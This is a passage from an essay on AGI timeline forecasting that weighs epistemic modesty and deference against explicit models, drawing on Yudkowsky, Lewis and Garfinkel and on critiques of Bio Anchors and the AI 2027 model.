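The story succeeded, and success is a hundred times as probable on Eliezer's figure as on Pat's. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the outcome, and he has the visitor admit that he never asked himself these questions in 2010. Yudkowsky also chose the example, and he would have had little reason to write about this project if it had failed. To compare the two methods fairly, someone would have to collect all the projects he would have given a 10% chance at the start and count how many succeeded.

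Pat's arithmetic is weak whatever the outcome, because it treats 500 good authors as equally likely to come first. Eliezer thinks he knows what other writers do wrong with supposedly intelligent characters, and if he is right, he isn't a random member of that group. Pat can fairly answer that most of the 500 probably think they know something similar. Eliezer would need evidence that his idea was better than theirs, and in 2010 he couldn't show anyone that evidence because he hadn't written the book.

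### What the agreement theorems require

Modesty also has some mathematics behind it. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. They must have the same *prior*, meaning the probabilities they would assign before seeing any private evidence, and both must revise it by the rules of probability. Their present probabilities must also be *common knowledge*, so that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Suppose that the first person has information I<sub>1</sub> and the second has I<sub>2</sub>. For any event E, Aumann's theorem is

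if P(E | I<sub>1</sub>) = p and P(E | I<sub>2</sub>) = q are common knowledge, then p = q

The two people may still have seen different evidence. For example, two doctors might both start at even odds that a patient has an infection, then run separate tests whose errors are unrelated. The first doctor's result is four times as likely if the patient is infected as if not, which puts her at 80%. The second doctor's result is half as likely if the patient is infected, which puts him at 33%. When they share these probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The combined odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, so both move to 67%. If both results had been four times as likely with an infection, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, and both doctors would move from 80% to 94%.

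The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result in their paper "Are Disagreements Honest?" They relaxed the requirement of perfect rationality but kept the shared prior, and concluded that honest people who seek the truth shouldn't knowingly go on disagreeing. If they do, at least one of them is making a mistake. Cowen and Hanson also considered people whose priors differ because each assumes he reasons better than others, and argued that people disapprove of this assumption when somebody else makes it.

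Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that it implies anyone should defer. The doctors end up agreeing because each tries to find the truth, and neither moves towards the other just to agree. They don't settle on the midpoint, which would be about 57% in the first case and 80% in the second. When two people still disagree, the theorem can't be used to determine which of them has made the mistake. If only one has, the other should keep his estimate.

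He thinks real people seldom meet the conditions, but he describes one case where he believes he did. He and his colleague Anna Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. He wanted to write a careful lesson that volunteers could read out at local meetings, while she wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. She understood his reasons and still disagreed. He spent about two months on the lesson, and it failed badly.

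Yudkowsky says he learned that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. Since then he has been reluctant to disagree with her once she has heard his arguments, and he treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. Ordinary modesty wouldn't have helped him, because Salamon wasn't a majority or an official expert, and an outsider comparing their records at the time would have backed Yudkowsky.

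So Yudkowsky does defer, but only to people who have shown him that they can judge reasoning as well as he can. But he has to apply this test himself, and somebody who is bad at recognising good reasoning will find few equals and feel just as justified as he does. Relying on his own test in this way is close to the self-favouring assumption that Cowen and Hanson reject.

His reply is that he didn't begin by assuming that his brain was better than other people's. He studied probability and common biases and practised avoiding them, and he says a good reasoner should take this into account when estimating his own reliability. He thinks a modest critic wants him to ignore these details and ask only how reliable people are on average when they believe they reason well. He gives the example of people who are dreaming, who usually believe they are awake. If people are dreaming about a third of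 the time that they believe they are awake, then by the critic's rule you should put the probability that you are awake now at 67%. Clearly you have better evidence than that, even though a dreamer couldn't make good use of it.

The example shows that a reasoner shouldn't discard evidence just because someone else might misuse it, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular person's training has worked. Once you are awake, being awake feels very different from dreaming, whereas good and bad judgment may feel much the same to the forecasters who have them. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that the rule is his own reconstruction, because advocates of modesty hadn't formally written down their position.

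### Humbali's argument from entropy

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the modest arguments to Humbali, whom he introduces as Pat Modesto's cousin. Humbali first wants everyone to treat Moravec's date of 2010 as a base rate and to move back toward it to the extent that they doubt their own estimates. After somebody estimates that evolution used 10<sup>43</sup> operations to produce the human brain, Humbali admits that his old base rate was hopelessly wrong and uses the new one in exactly the same way. By the end of the dialogue, he is using Open Philanthropy's forecast as his base rate.

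Humbali then offers a proof that doubt should make Eliezer's timeline longer. Eliezer's behaviour implies a median earlier than 2050, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years. His distribution therefore has lower *entropy*, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Humbali thinks that if Eliezer admits he might be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely, which would move his median later.

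We can check this with the simplest kind of timeline, in which AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't already arrived. If that chance is λ per year, treated as a continuous rate, the median wait is m = ln 2 / λ. The entropy, in units called nats, is

H = 1 − ln λ = 1 + ln(m / ln 2)

| Median wait | Entropy | AGI within 30 years | No AGI within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
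| 10 years | 3.7 nats | 87.5% | practically 0 |
| 30 years | 4.8 nats | 50% | practically 0 |
| 300 years | 7.1 nats | 6.7% | 9.9% |
| 50,000 years | 12.2 nats | 0.04% | 98.6% |

Humbali is right that entropy rises with the median, but it rises without limit, so his argument gives no reason to stop at 2050. Eliezer asks him about a median of 50,000 years from now, which someone might choose because our species has already gone about that long without building AGI. Humbali's measure makes this an extremely unconfident forecast. Yet it puts about 99% on AGI not arriving in the next thousand years (98.6% with a constant yearly chance), and Humbali has to admit that he would call anyone who gave that probability overconfident.

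Entropy also depends on how we measure time. Suppose we use the logarithm of the waiting time, so that the step from 10 years to 100 counts as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. All four timelines in the table then have the same entropy, about 1.6 nats, because changing the median only shifts the distribution along the scale. Humbali's argument works only on the ordinary calendar scale, and self-doubt isn't a reason to prefer that scale.

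Humbali retreats to saying that nobody can be more uncertain than someone whose median is 30 years, because a later median would mean that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one would mean that it probably will. This is true for the 30-year cutoff that Humbali chose, but someone with a median of 10 years is just as uncertain about whether AGI will arrive within 10 years.

Doubt about a model can still change a forecast if the forecaster has something to fall back on. If she puts probability w on her own model being worthless, her overall forecast is

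P = (1 − w) × P<sub>own</sub> + w × P<sub>fallback</sub>

Suppose her model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, and she thinks there is a 30% chance the model is worthless. If she falls back on the 15% in Cotra's report, ignoring the difference between AGI and TAI, her forecast drops to about 47%. If she falls back on a friend who says 80%, it rises to 66%. The more she doubts her model, the further her forecast moves, but whether it rises or falls depends on which fallback she uses.

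When Eliezer presses him, Humbali says that the natural fallback is the opinion of the people he spends time with and considers "credible". Eliezer asks why it shouldn't be the opinion of everyone on Earth. He adds that he already admits he could be wrong in either direction, and that he will let Humbali know if he ever comes to regard Humbali as an equal. Until then, he does not count Humbali's existence alone as an argument.

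Yudkowsky wins this exchange easily, partly because he also wrote Humbali's side of it. Humbali never makes his best argument, which is that when capable people see the same evidence and reach later dates, their conclusions are evidence about what that evidence supports.

### Lewis's case for deferring

Gregory Lewis (2017), who worked on catastrophic biological risks, makes a very strong form of that argument in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He thinks that your own opinion should count for no more than that of any one other person who is equally well placed to judge. According to a bibliographic entry for Lewis, he first posted the essay on 29 October 2017, two weeks before *Blind Empiricism* appeared, so it isn't a reply to that chapter.

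In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After they tell each other everything they know about one tree, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would have no reason to favour either of them and should say 60%. Over thousands of similar trees, averaging their estimates would serve him better than always siding with Adam. Adam knows everything that the outsider knows about how reliable the two of them are, so if he stays at 80%, he is favouring an opinion because it is his. His 80% already reflects what he saw when he looked at the leaves, so he would be counting them twice if he gave them as a reason for not moving.

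The argument becomes stronger with more people. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, the typical error of their average guess falls with the square root of the number of people. The average of ten guesses is then about three times as accurate as one person's guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. Lewis thinks that on most topics you should find the experts and believe what they agree on, and that if they don't agree, you shouldn't be confident in any answer.

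Lewis answers several of Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky says that a consistently modest person would have to believe in God, since most people do. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He largely discounts the number of believers, because they didn't reach their belief independently, and gives more weight to the fact that well-informed people tend to be atheists. He compares thinkers with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong to venture capitalists, because these thinkers' bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still fail more often than not. He would therefore trust a consensus somewhat less when such a person attacks it, but would not adopt that person's view.

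He also admits that it can be hard to know whom to defer to. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have said that nobody was about to make a bomb thousands of times more powerful, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. To choose the physicists, you have to decide that the question is really about physics, which already means reasoning about the subject yourself.

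Anyone who wants to defer about AGI has the same problem, because it isn't clear who the relevant experts are. They might be people who build AI systems, people with good forecasting records, economists, or researchers who study AI's dangers. These groups have given quite different dates, and they have read one another's reports, so their errors aren't independent. An onlooker can still follow Lewis's rule, but will mostly end up unsure. Lewis accepts this, and says that modesty offers "a counsel of despair" where experts are hopelessly divided. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to say "I don't know".

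If everyone deferred, nobody would find out anything new, and opinions could spread by repetition. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, while Charlie reaches 40% on his own. If Charlie then averages all three current figures, he gets 60% instead of the 53% average of their original opinions, because Adam's opinion is in effect counted one and a half times. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports unpublished simulations of a similar problem, in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. The more weight each person gives to the crowd's average so far, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight.

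Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers. The first is what you would believe "by my lights", from your own study of the question, and the second is what you believe all things considered, after allowing for everyone else's views. Lewis recommends usually telling people the first, so that they can combine it with their own, and acting on the second. According to another commenter on Lewis's essay, people in this community began to settle on the distinction in 2008, in comments on a post by Hal Finney about what to call the two kinds of belief. Yudkowsky and Salamon both took part.

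Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about less than their titles suggest once the two numbers are kept apart. Both want people to build their own explanations and say what those explanations imply. Lewis thinks people should then act mostly on the consensus, but Yudkowsky thinks they may act on their own conclusions when they have good reason to believe the consensus is unreliable. For AGI dates, where there is little consensus to act on, they differ mainly over how much weight to give each of the people who disagree.

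### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

Many of Yudkowsky's readers defer to him, even though he tells people not to defer. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objected to this in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (June 2022). He argues that Yudkowsky has a mixed record of predicting technology and a habit of making dramatic claims with too much confidence. Garfinkel wrote it after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a post he took to mean that everyone was virtually certain to die soon. The post caused a strong reaction despite containing few new arguments, which Garfinkel took as a sign that people were responding to Yudkowsky's opinion itself.

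At the start of the essay, Garfinkel called deference reasonable for people who don't yet know much about AI. There were good reasons to listen to Yudkowsky, who had probably thought about the risks for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's mistakes were at least as strong a reason for doubt. He concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers, or of a typical member of Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team.

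Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to show how the two sides balance. He had also used the first examples that came to mind, and he called them cherry-picked in the essay because he wasn't sure they were representative. He still thought they revealed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected the excuse that anyone's youthful writing contains mistakes, since few young people start an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within a decade. He also denied that the first person to take an idea seriously must be the best judge of whether it is true, since that person may be attached to the idea or may have been early only because they are too easily convinced.

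One critic replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who do pioneering work, and that most other researchers have no comparable list of errors because they never made such large claims. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that people mainly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously, and need exact probabilities less. By that standard, the critic thought Yudkowsky had done very well, since the effective altruism movement had moved a long way towards his views over the previous decade. The critic also said that counting errors rewards people who speak rarely, and people who report a cautious blend of everyone's opinions instead of their own. Listeners who defer to this second group are relying on people who have themselves deferred to others.

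Garfinkel answered that being an innovative thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different things. By 2022 the people he was addressing already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of catastrophe was nearer 5% or 99%. The critic gives a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments carefully, but I think Garfinkel's point matters more to a funder, who needs probabilities to choose between projects that would produce results in five years and in thirty. By Yudkowsky's own standard, a person's existence isn't an argument, whether that person is Humbali or Yudkowsky, so a reader who hasn't found Yudkowsky's reasons convincing needn't move their forecast towards "well before 2050".

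### Modesty with and without a model

A person can use an explicit model without being modest. Bio Anchors contradicted what Karnofsky took to be the common opinion in 2021, that transformative AI by 2036 wasn't worth thinking about. Cotra derived her probabilities from her own assumptions, and someone who simply deferred to majority opinion would have had no use for them. A person can also be modest without a model, by asking a few respected friends for their median dates for AGI and adopting the middle one.

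At the end of the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky has Eliezer acknowledge that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali. As far as Eliezer could tell, it had mostly kept its discussion of timelines to the facts about AI, which he calls "a more proper and dignified stance" than his own. Yudkowsky's complaint against Humbali is therefore separate from his complaint against Bio Anchors, and the entropy example, even if persuasive, is not evidence about whether Cotra's estimates were any good.

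Lewis suggests combining the two practices by being "immodest only for the web of belief, but modest for the weights". People would decide for themselves how the considerations fit together and take the numbers from others. The comparison that used the superforecasters' answers in Cotra's formula follows this approach almost exactly. An explicit model makes this partial deference possible because a user can accept the superforecasters' estimate of hardware prices without accepting their opinion about AGI.

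Open Philanthropy comes closest to modesty in Karnofsky's adjustment for the burden of proof, which lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2060 from 60–65% to 50%. Like Humbali, he moves towards later dates out of caution, but he doesn't move towards anyone else's forecast. He also reports the probability before and after, much as Lewis recommends, so anyone who thinks the adjustment is a mistake can undo it.

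Whether it is a mistake depends on what his 60% to 65% already includes. If the figure comes only from the argument about computation, it makes sense to lower it, because so few technologies have ever changed the world that much. If he had that history in mind when he judged how surprised he would be, he is counting it twice, like Adam with his leaves. The term "burden of proof" also comes from settings such as criminal trials, where one kind of error is worse than the other and the court tries harder to avoid it. For someone preparing for dangerous AI, expecting it too late could easily be the worse error, and shifting the probability towards later dates makes that error more likely.

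## What writing a model down does for a group

A forecaster working alone doesn't have to write down her reasoning, but Open Philanthropy's researchers were writing for colleagues who approved grants and for outsiders who wanted to know why. Advocates of writing out the whole calculation claim that it exposes hidden assumptions, shows people where they disagree, and lets those without an expert's experience check or reuse the expert's work. Readers have tested these claims on Bio Anchors and, more severely, on the model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025.

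### Open Philanthropy's rules for showing its reasoning

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy described the organisation's standard in a 2017 guide, "Reasoning Transparency". He asks writers to begin with their main conclusions, identify the considerations that matter most to them, and say how confident they are in each important claim and what supports it. The support might be a careful review of twenty studies, one abstract, or a vague impression from years in a field. He accepts a vague impression as long as readers can tell that it is one. By this standard, Cotra did well to admit that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress, because she told readers which of her numbers to distrust.

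In "Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking" (2014), Karnofsky had already warned against relying on a single calculation. In sequence thinking, people break a decision into a chain of questions, answer each with their best guess, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several separate perspectives and limit the weight of any perspective they are very unsure about. If a chain of guesses implies that one project is worth a thousand times as much as any other, a sequence thinker gives it all the money, while a cluster thinker counts the result as one consideration in its favour. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was good for discussion, since other people can follow and challenge each step, but he preferred cluster thinking for the final decision.

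Open Philanthropy similarly divided its budget among several worldviews instead of putting all of it behind the one it thought most likely to be right. It did so partly because it found more than one of them plausible, and partly because additional money does less good the more funding a cause already has.

Kokotajlo went further than Karnofsky in relying on one model. In a comment quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he compares Cotra's framework to a climate model and says it is a mistake to average its dates with those from other methods, such as extending the growth of the world economy. He thinks everyone should start from her framework and put whatever else they know into its inputs. Someone who expects a shortage of data to hold AI back, for example, can enter a much larger requirement that declines at a different rate. This would keep everyone's disagreements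 in one place, but it would remove the protection Karnofsky wanted against an error in the form of the model.

### What readers did with Bio Anchors

Cotra's written report let other people check what she had assumed. About half of *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is quotation, and when Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky had misread her, he could point to the section headed "What if TAI is developed through a different path?" If Cotra had kept her forecast in her head, she would have had to remember, after hearing the objection, what she had originally meant.

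Readers could also see what Cotra had left out. The participant who defended biological anchors in the 2025 discussion thinks her dates were too late mainly because she didn't include the speedup that AI would bring to research before it became transformative. Davidson's compute-centric model added that speedup. Somebody who did much of the engineering for it says that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting criticism and checking that the results held up. If a forecaster says only "about 2050", nobody can tell whether the date allows for research done by AI, and the forecaster may not know either.

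Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (2021) shows how readers can use a model to find the source of a disagreement. He asked readers to imagine that AI researchers in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times as much computation (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs"), and described several systems they might build with it. The largest training runs of the time used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so this meant runs of about 10<sup>35</sup>. Cotra's distribution gave roughly even odds that this would be enough for transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. Kokotajlo thought it very likely would be. He and Cotra could therefore discuss what people could do with 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP instead of the general question of whether AGI was near.

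Other critics objected to particular numbers. The blogger Nostalgebraist and the researcher Marius Hobbhahn each published a list of inputs they distrusted. A participant in the 2025 discussion accepted the structure of Cotra's calculation but called two of her anchors, the genome and evolution, obviously wrong. He thought only the smaller estimates were plausible, and that they implied TAI would be fairly easy to build.

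These readers didn't come to agree on a date. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that even Cotra's aggressive inputs gave a median of 2040. Kokotajlo's 2030 is earlier, and so are the earliest medians Karnofsky heard from other readers, although he doesn't say which inputs those readers changed. A modeller who tries pessimistic and optimistic settings is still choosing settings she finds reasonable, and informed people may disagree with her by more than her range suggests.

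Yudkowsky's disagreement doesn't correspond to any number in the spreadsheet. When someone mentioned that Kokotajlo had built on Cotra's work, Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't imagine how anyone could build something sound on it. People can trace a disagreement to a number in a model only if they accept the model's general form. A critic who rejects the form can still use the model to identify the first step he rejects, which for Yudkowsky is the step from biology to computation.

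People did reuse the work, though they dispute how much. Kokotajlo confirmed that he thinks of his later forecasts as building on Cotra's. Another participant found this strange and thought the later models obviously didn't build on hers. Other researchers reused her work more clearly when they put the superforecasters' numbers into her formula, and so did Karnofsky, who calls the report his "biggest non-trust-based input" on timelines. Karnofsky isn't a machine learning researcher, and without something like Bio Anchors he would have had to choose which researchers to believe. He still had to trust Cotra on many details, but he could see which ones and ask somebody else about them.

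### How the AI 2027 model worked

*AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it with five research appendices and the code for their simulations. None of them had 2027 as their median date, but they argued it was plausible. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

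titotal (2025), a computational physicist, checked the forecast in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique covers only the first step, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

The simpler of the team's two methods starts from METR's measurements of AI's *time horizon*. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters extrapolated this horizon until it was long enough, in their opinion, for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose a horizon of ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They added a few months for the system to become cheap, then shortened the wait because AI would help with AI research. The program repeated the calculation many times, drawing most of the numbers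 at random from ranges, to produce a distribution of dates.

Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to steady growth, in which the horizon doubles every T<sub>0</sub> months, and about 40% to accelerating growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the horizon has to double n times, the waits are

steady: t = n × T<sub>0</sub>

accelerating: t = T<sub>0</sub> × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>) = 10 × T<sub>0</sub> × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>)

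Their central estimate of T<sub>0</sub> was 4.5 months, so the accelerating wait can never exceed 45 months, the point at which the horizon becomes infinite. The table gives the waits for both thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and omitting the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Horizon at the start | Growth | Months until it reaches 1.5 months | Months until it reaches 10 years |
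|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Steady | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | Accelerating | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Steady | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Accelerating | 45 | 45 |

The forecasters set the starting horizon, the length of task an AI can handle, at 15 minutes. A Reddit user changed it to 15 nanoseconds in the published code. An AI with that horizon would be useless, yet on the accelerating curve it becomes a superhuman coder in under four years. With this change, the full simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely date, though the median moved to 2035.

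### What the audit found

The team's write-up described the accelerating curve in a sentence and gave no equation for it, so titotal had to derive one. The code used the same 10% in every run, although few other numbers had as much effect on the date. The team's main argument for acceleration was that moving from week-long tasks to year-long ones might require fewer new skills than moving from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. titotal doubts this, because an amateur can do a week's work by following tutorials but would need years of experience to do a year-long job well.

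Past data don't settle which curve to use. METR had measured only 11 systems, and titotal fitted two different curves to them almost equally well. Both curves had three parameters and grew faster than an exponential, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The adjustment for AI's help with research caused a further problem. The program set the overall speed of progress at

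V = (V<sub>algorithms</sub> + 1) / 2

where the 1 stands for growth in computation, which the help doesn't affect. V<sub>algorithms</sub> starts at about 1.1 and rises as AI approaches the superhuman coder. Since the adjustment applied to every run, even the "steady" curve accelerated. When titotal ran the equation backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same write-up, was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. Yudkowsky had proposed a backward test of this kind for Bio Anchors without running it. With the *AI 2027* code, an outsider could run one in his spare time.

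The write-up's preferred method was its second, which first estimates when AI will reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores that reached this level between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence. But instead of the curve, the simulation used date ranges entered by Lifland (September 2025 to January 2031) and Jurkovic (August 2025 to November 2026). The curve also depended on assuming that scores would level off at 2.0, well above the best human's score. A curve fitted without that assumption levelled off almost at once and never reached 1.5.

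The website also had a graph that readers took for the model's prediction. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, though the model used 10%. The graph had one wrong data point, and leaving out the two earliest systems made the curve look like a better fit. Lifland confirmed that the curve hadn't come from the model and was meant only to give a rough sense of the model. By then, Kokotajlo had said that a new AI system's result was consistent with the curve, and had called this weak evidence.

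### What the authors conceded and changed

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, and he and Kokotajlo responded the day it was published. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and unclear explanations.

| Criticism | Response |
|---|---|
| One argument for acceleration, based on shorter delays before companies release their models, points the other way | Lifland agreed to remove it |
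| The 10% had no range of uncertainty | Lifland's updated model, already online when the critique appeared, gives it one |
| The public graph doesn't come from the model | Lifland plotted real runs and agreed that the graph doesn't represent them |
| The simulation ignores the RE-Bench curve | Lifland said the curve had "informed" the estimates, and promised to correct the website |
| Nothing justifies the accelerating curve | The authors disagreed, and the updated model has about a 90% chance of acceleration at some point |

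Kokotajlo and Lifland said the errors did not undermine their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median significantly, then added a note saying that the resulting changes plausibly might. They also called their forecast "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art" and challenged others to do better.

Lifland's update had already moved his dates about two years later, to a median of 2030 under his preferred method. In December 2025 the team replaced its model with a new one, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. They said the change came mostly from expecting AI to help less with research before that point. That was one of the parts of the old model that titotal had criticized, so a reader can connect the revision to a particular weakness, though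 the team may have had other reasons for it.

The critic also made mistakes that others could correct. In the original critique, titotal accused the forecasters of a falsehood for leaving the time to reach the RE-Bench score out of their summary. The forecasters had listed it in another table, and titotal withdrew the accusation and apologised. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match between the model and past data. That is a reasonable complaint about the RE-Bench curve, since forecasters may depart from a fitted curve when they know something it leaves out, though they should tell readers when they do.

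### Whether anyone could have audited a hunch

If Kokotajlo and Lifland had published the story with only a note saying that, after years of following AI, they found 2027 plausible, a critic could have examined their earlier predictions or offered a different opinion. No reader could have found that one number hardly varied when it should have, or that the forecast disagreed with Jurkovic's own view of the recent past, and Kokotajlo and Lifland might never have noticed these problems themselves.

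Some of the errors were possible only because there was a model. An intuitive forecaster doesn't draw a curve and then ignore it, or publish a graph from the wrong equation. These mistakes made the forecast look better supported than it was, and a plain statement of opinion would have misled fewer people. The problem with the accelerating curve can arise without a model, because someone who simply feels that progress is speeding up may be making the same assumption. Until they write it down, they can't see that it implies an infinite horizon within four years.

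The audit was also limited to the reasoning that had been written down. Once the horizon reaches about a hundred hours, the second method adds a series of "gaps", each the forecasters' direct guess at how long some remaining difficulty will take. By titotal's estimate, the gaps total about 24.5 months, compared with 18 for the growth of the horizon. In the critique, titotal says little about them because they concern a technology nobody has built and can't be checked, but does point out that one gap is inconsistent with the rest of the model. It is based on the horizon doubling every three months, although on the accelerating curve each doubling would by then take little more than a month. Outsiders can therefore check whether a forecaster's guesses agree with one another, but agreement doesn't show that the guesses are right.

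Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will study it closely. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts how its author had run the simulation earlier, found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange it was, along with several other problems. The critique came more than two months after the scenario, when the graph had already spread, and most people who saw the graph will never read the corrections. A group benefits from an open model only if somebody has the skill and patience to examine it and the people who rely on it hear what that person finds.

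### False precision

Critics of explicit models often object that a calculated date looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. At the end of his critique of *AI 2027*, titotal draws six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible argument for which measurements to trust. Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. The *AI 2027* distributions were already wide, but titotal says they severely underestimate the real uncertainty, and that he has seen people base life decisions on them.

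titotal declines to offer a forecast of his own, because he thinks it would only make people overconfident, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice, but titotal argued for it by building additional explicit models. Six written curves are more convincing than a general warning that the data settle little, and a reader who disagrees can say which curve to discard. Writing a model down may encourage false precision, but it also lets other people measure how much of the precision is false.

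The title of *AI 2027* probably did more than the calculations to suggest a precise date. The website said that 2027 wasn't a confident prediction, but few people repeat a website's qualifications along with its title. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky says he thought the title would damage the authors' credibility when 2027 came, but he didn't object because he expected it to have no effect. One of the authors replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected, and Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error on his part. The author who replied now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

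### Pressure on the numbers

In the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Owen Cotton-Barratt described Open Philanthropy's reports as honest attempts to work out what was true and to let others engage with the reasoning. He granted that the authors' employment by a large funder complicated matters somewhat, but he considered this minor compared with the value of having anyone move the discussion forward in such detail.

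Yudkowsky replied that the researchers were indeed earnest, but had failed to see how hard it is to form beliefs about timelines that aren't influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". A modeller under that kind of pressure can reach a more respectable forecast without lying, by choosing the more respectable end of each range.

Yudkowsky also suspects that forecasters tell Open Philanthropy what it wants to hear. He said that a funder could hire superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant checked the tournament he assumed Yudkowsky meant and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. He also pointed out that they had expected the largest training runs to cost far less than Cotra had predicted. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should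 have leaned towards faster progress, as its own staff did.

Yudkowsky replied that an organisation may secretly want disagreement in the safe direction. He cited a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views and, he says, gave all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. But if both agreeing and disagreeing with the funder count as signs of pressure, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Yudkowsky partly accepted the simpler explanation that the superforecasters had honestly made a bad forecast.

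Written inputs helped in this exchange because the participants could compare the superforecasters' figures with Cotra's and see which way each leaned. Readers can also see that Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main sources had measured, but they can't tell from the inputs whether pressure influenced that choice.

### Forecasts that people kept private

A group can inspect only the forecasts that its members publish. One participant in the 2025 discussion remembers a private talk in 2018 by two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

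Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave more definite evidence in the same month. In 2017 he had asked well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The medians of their curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

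If people with short timelines keep quiet while people with longer ones publish, an outsider who reads every public forecast will think informed people expect AGI later than they do. Checking the published models won't reveal this bias, because the missing forecasts aren't in them. Ord's exercise also shows that people can record intuitions without a model. His colleagues drew curves that somebody can score later. But they wrote down no causes or arithmetic, so nobody can tell from the curves why one person said 2024 and another 2079.

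A participant suggested that people who can't publish a belief should publish a hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different string. A forecaster could post the hash in 2018 and release the text in 2025 to prove she hadn't altered it. This would help her establish a record only if she had to reveal every text she had hashed. Otherwise, she could post hashes of ten forecasts and release only the most accurate one. The hash also wouldn't have helped anyone make plans in 2018, because the forecast itself was still hidden.

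Secrecy may sometimes serve a good purpose. When the defender of biological anchors was at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, he asked one of the funder's staff about a belief. The staff member refused to answer, so that grantees wouldn't shape their work to fit the organisation's opinions. The defender found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to copy anyone. The staff member was trying to prevent the kind of pressure Yudkowsky describes, but could do so only by being less open.

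### The 2025 dispute over funding

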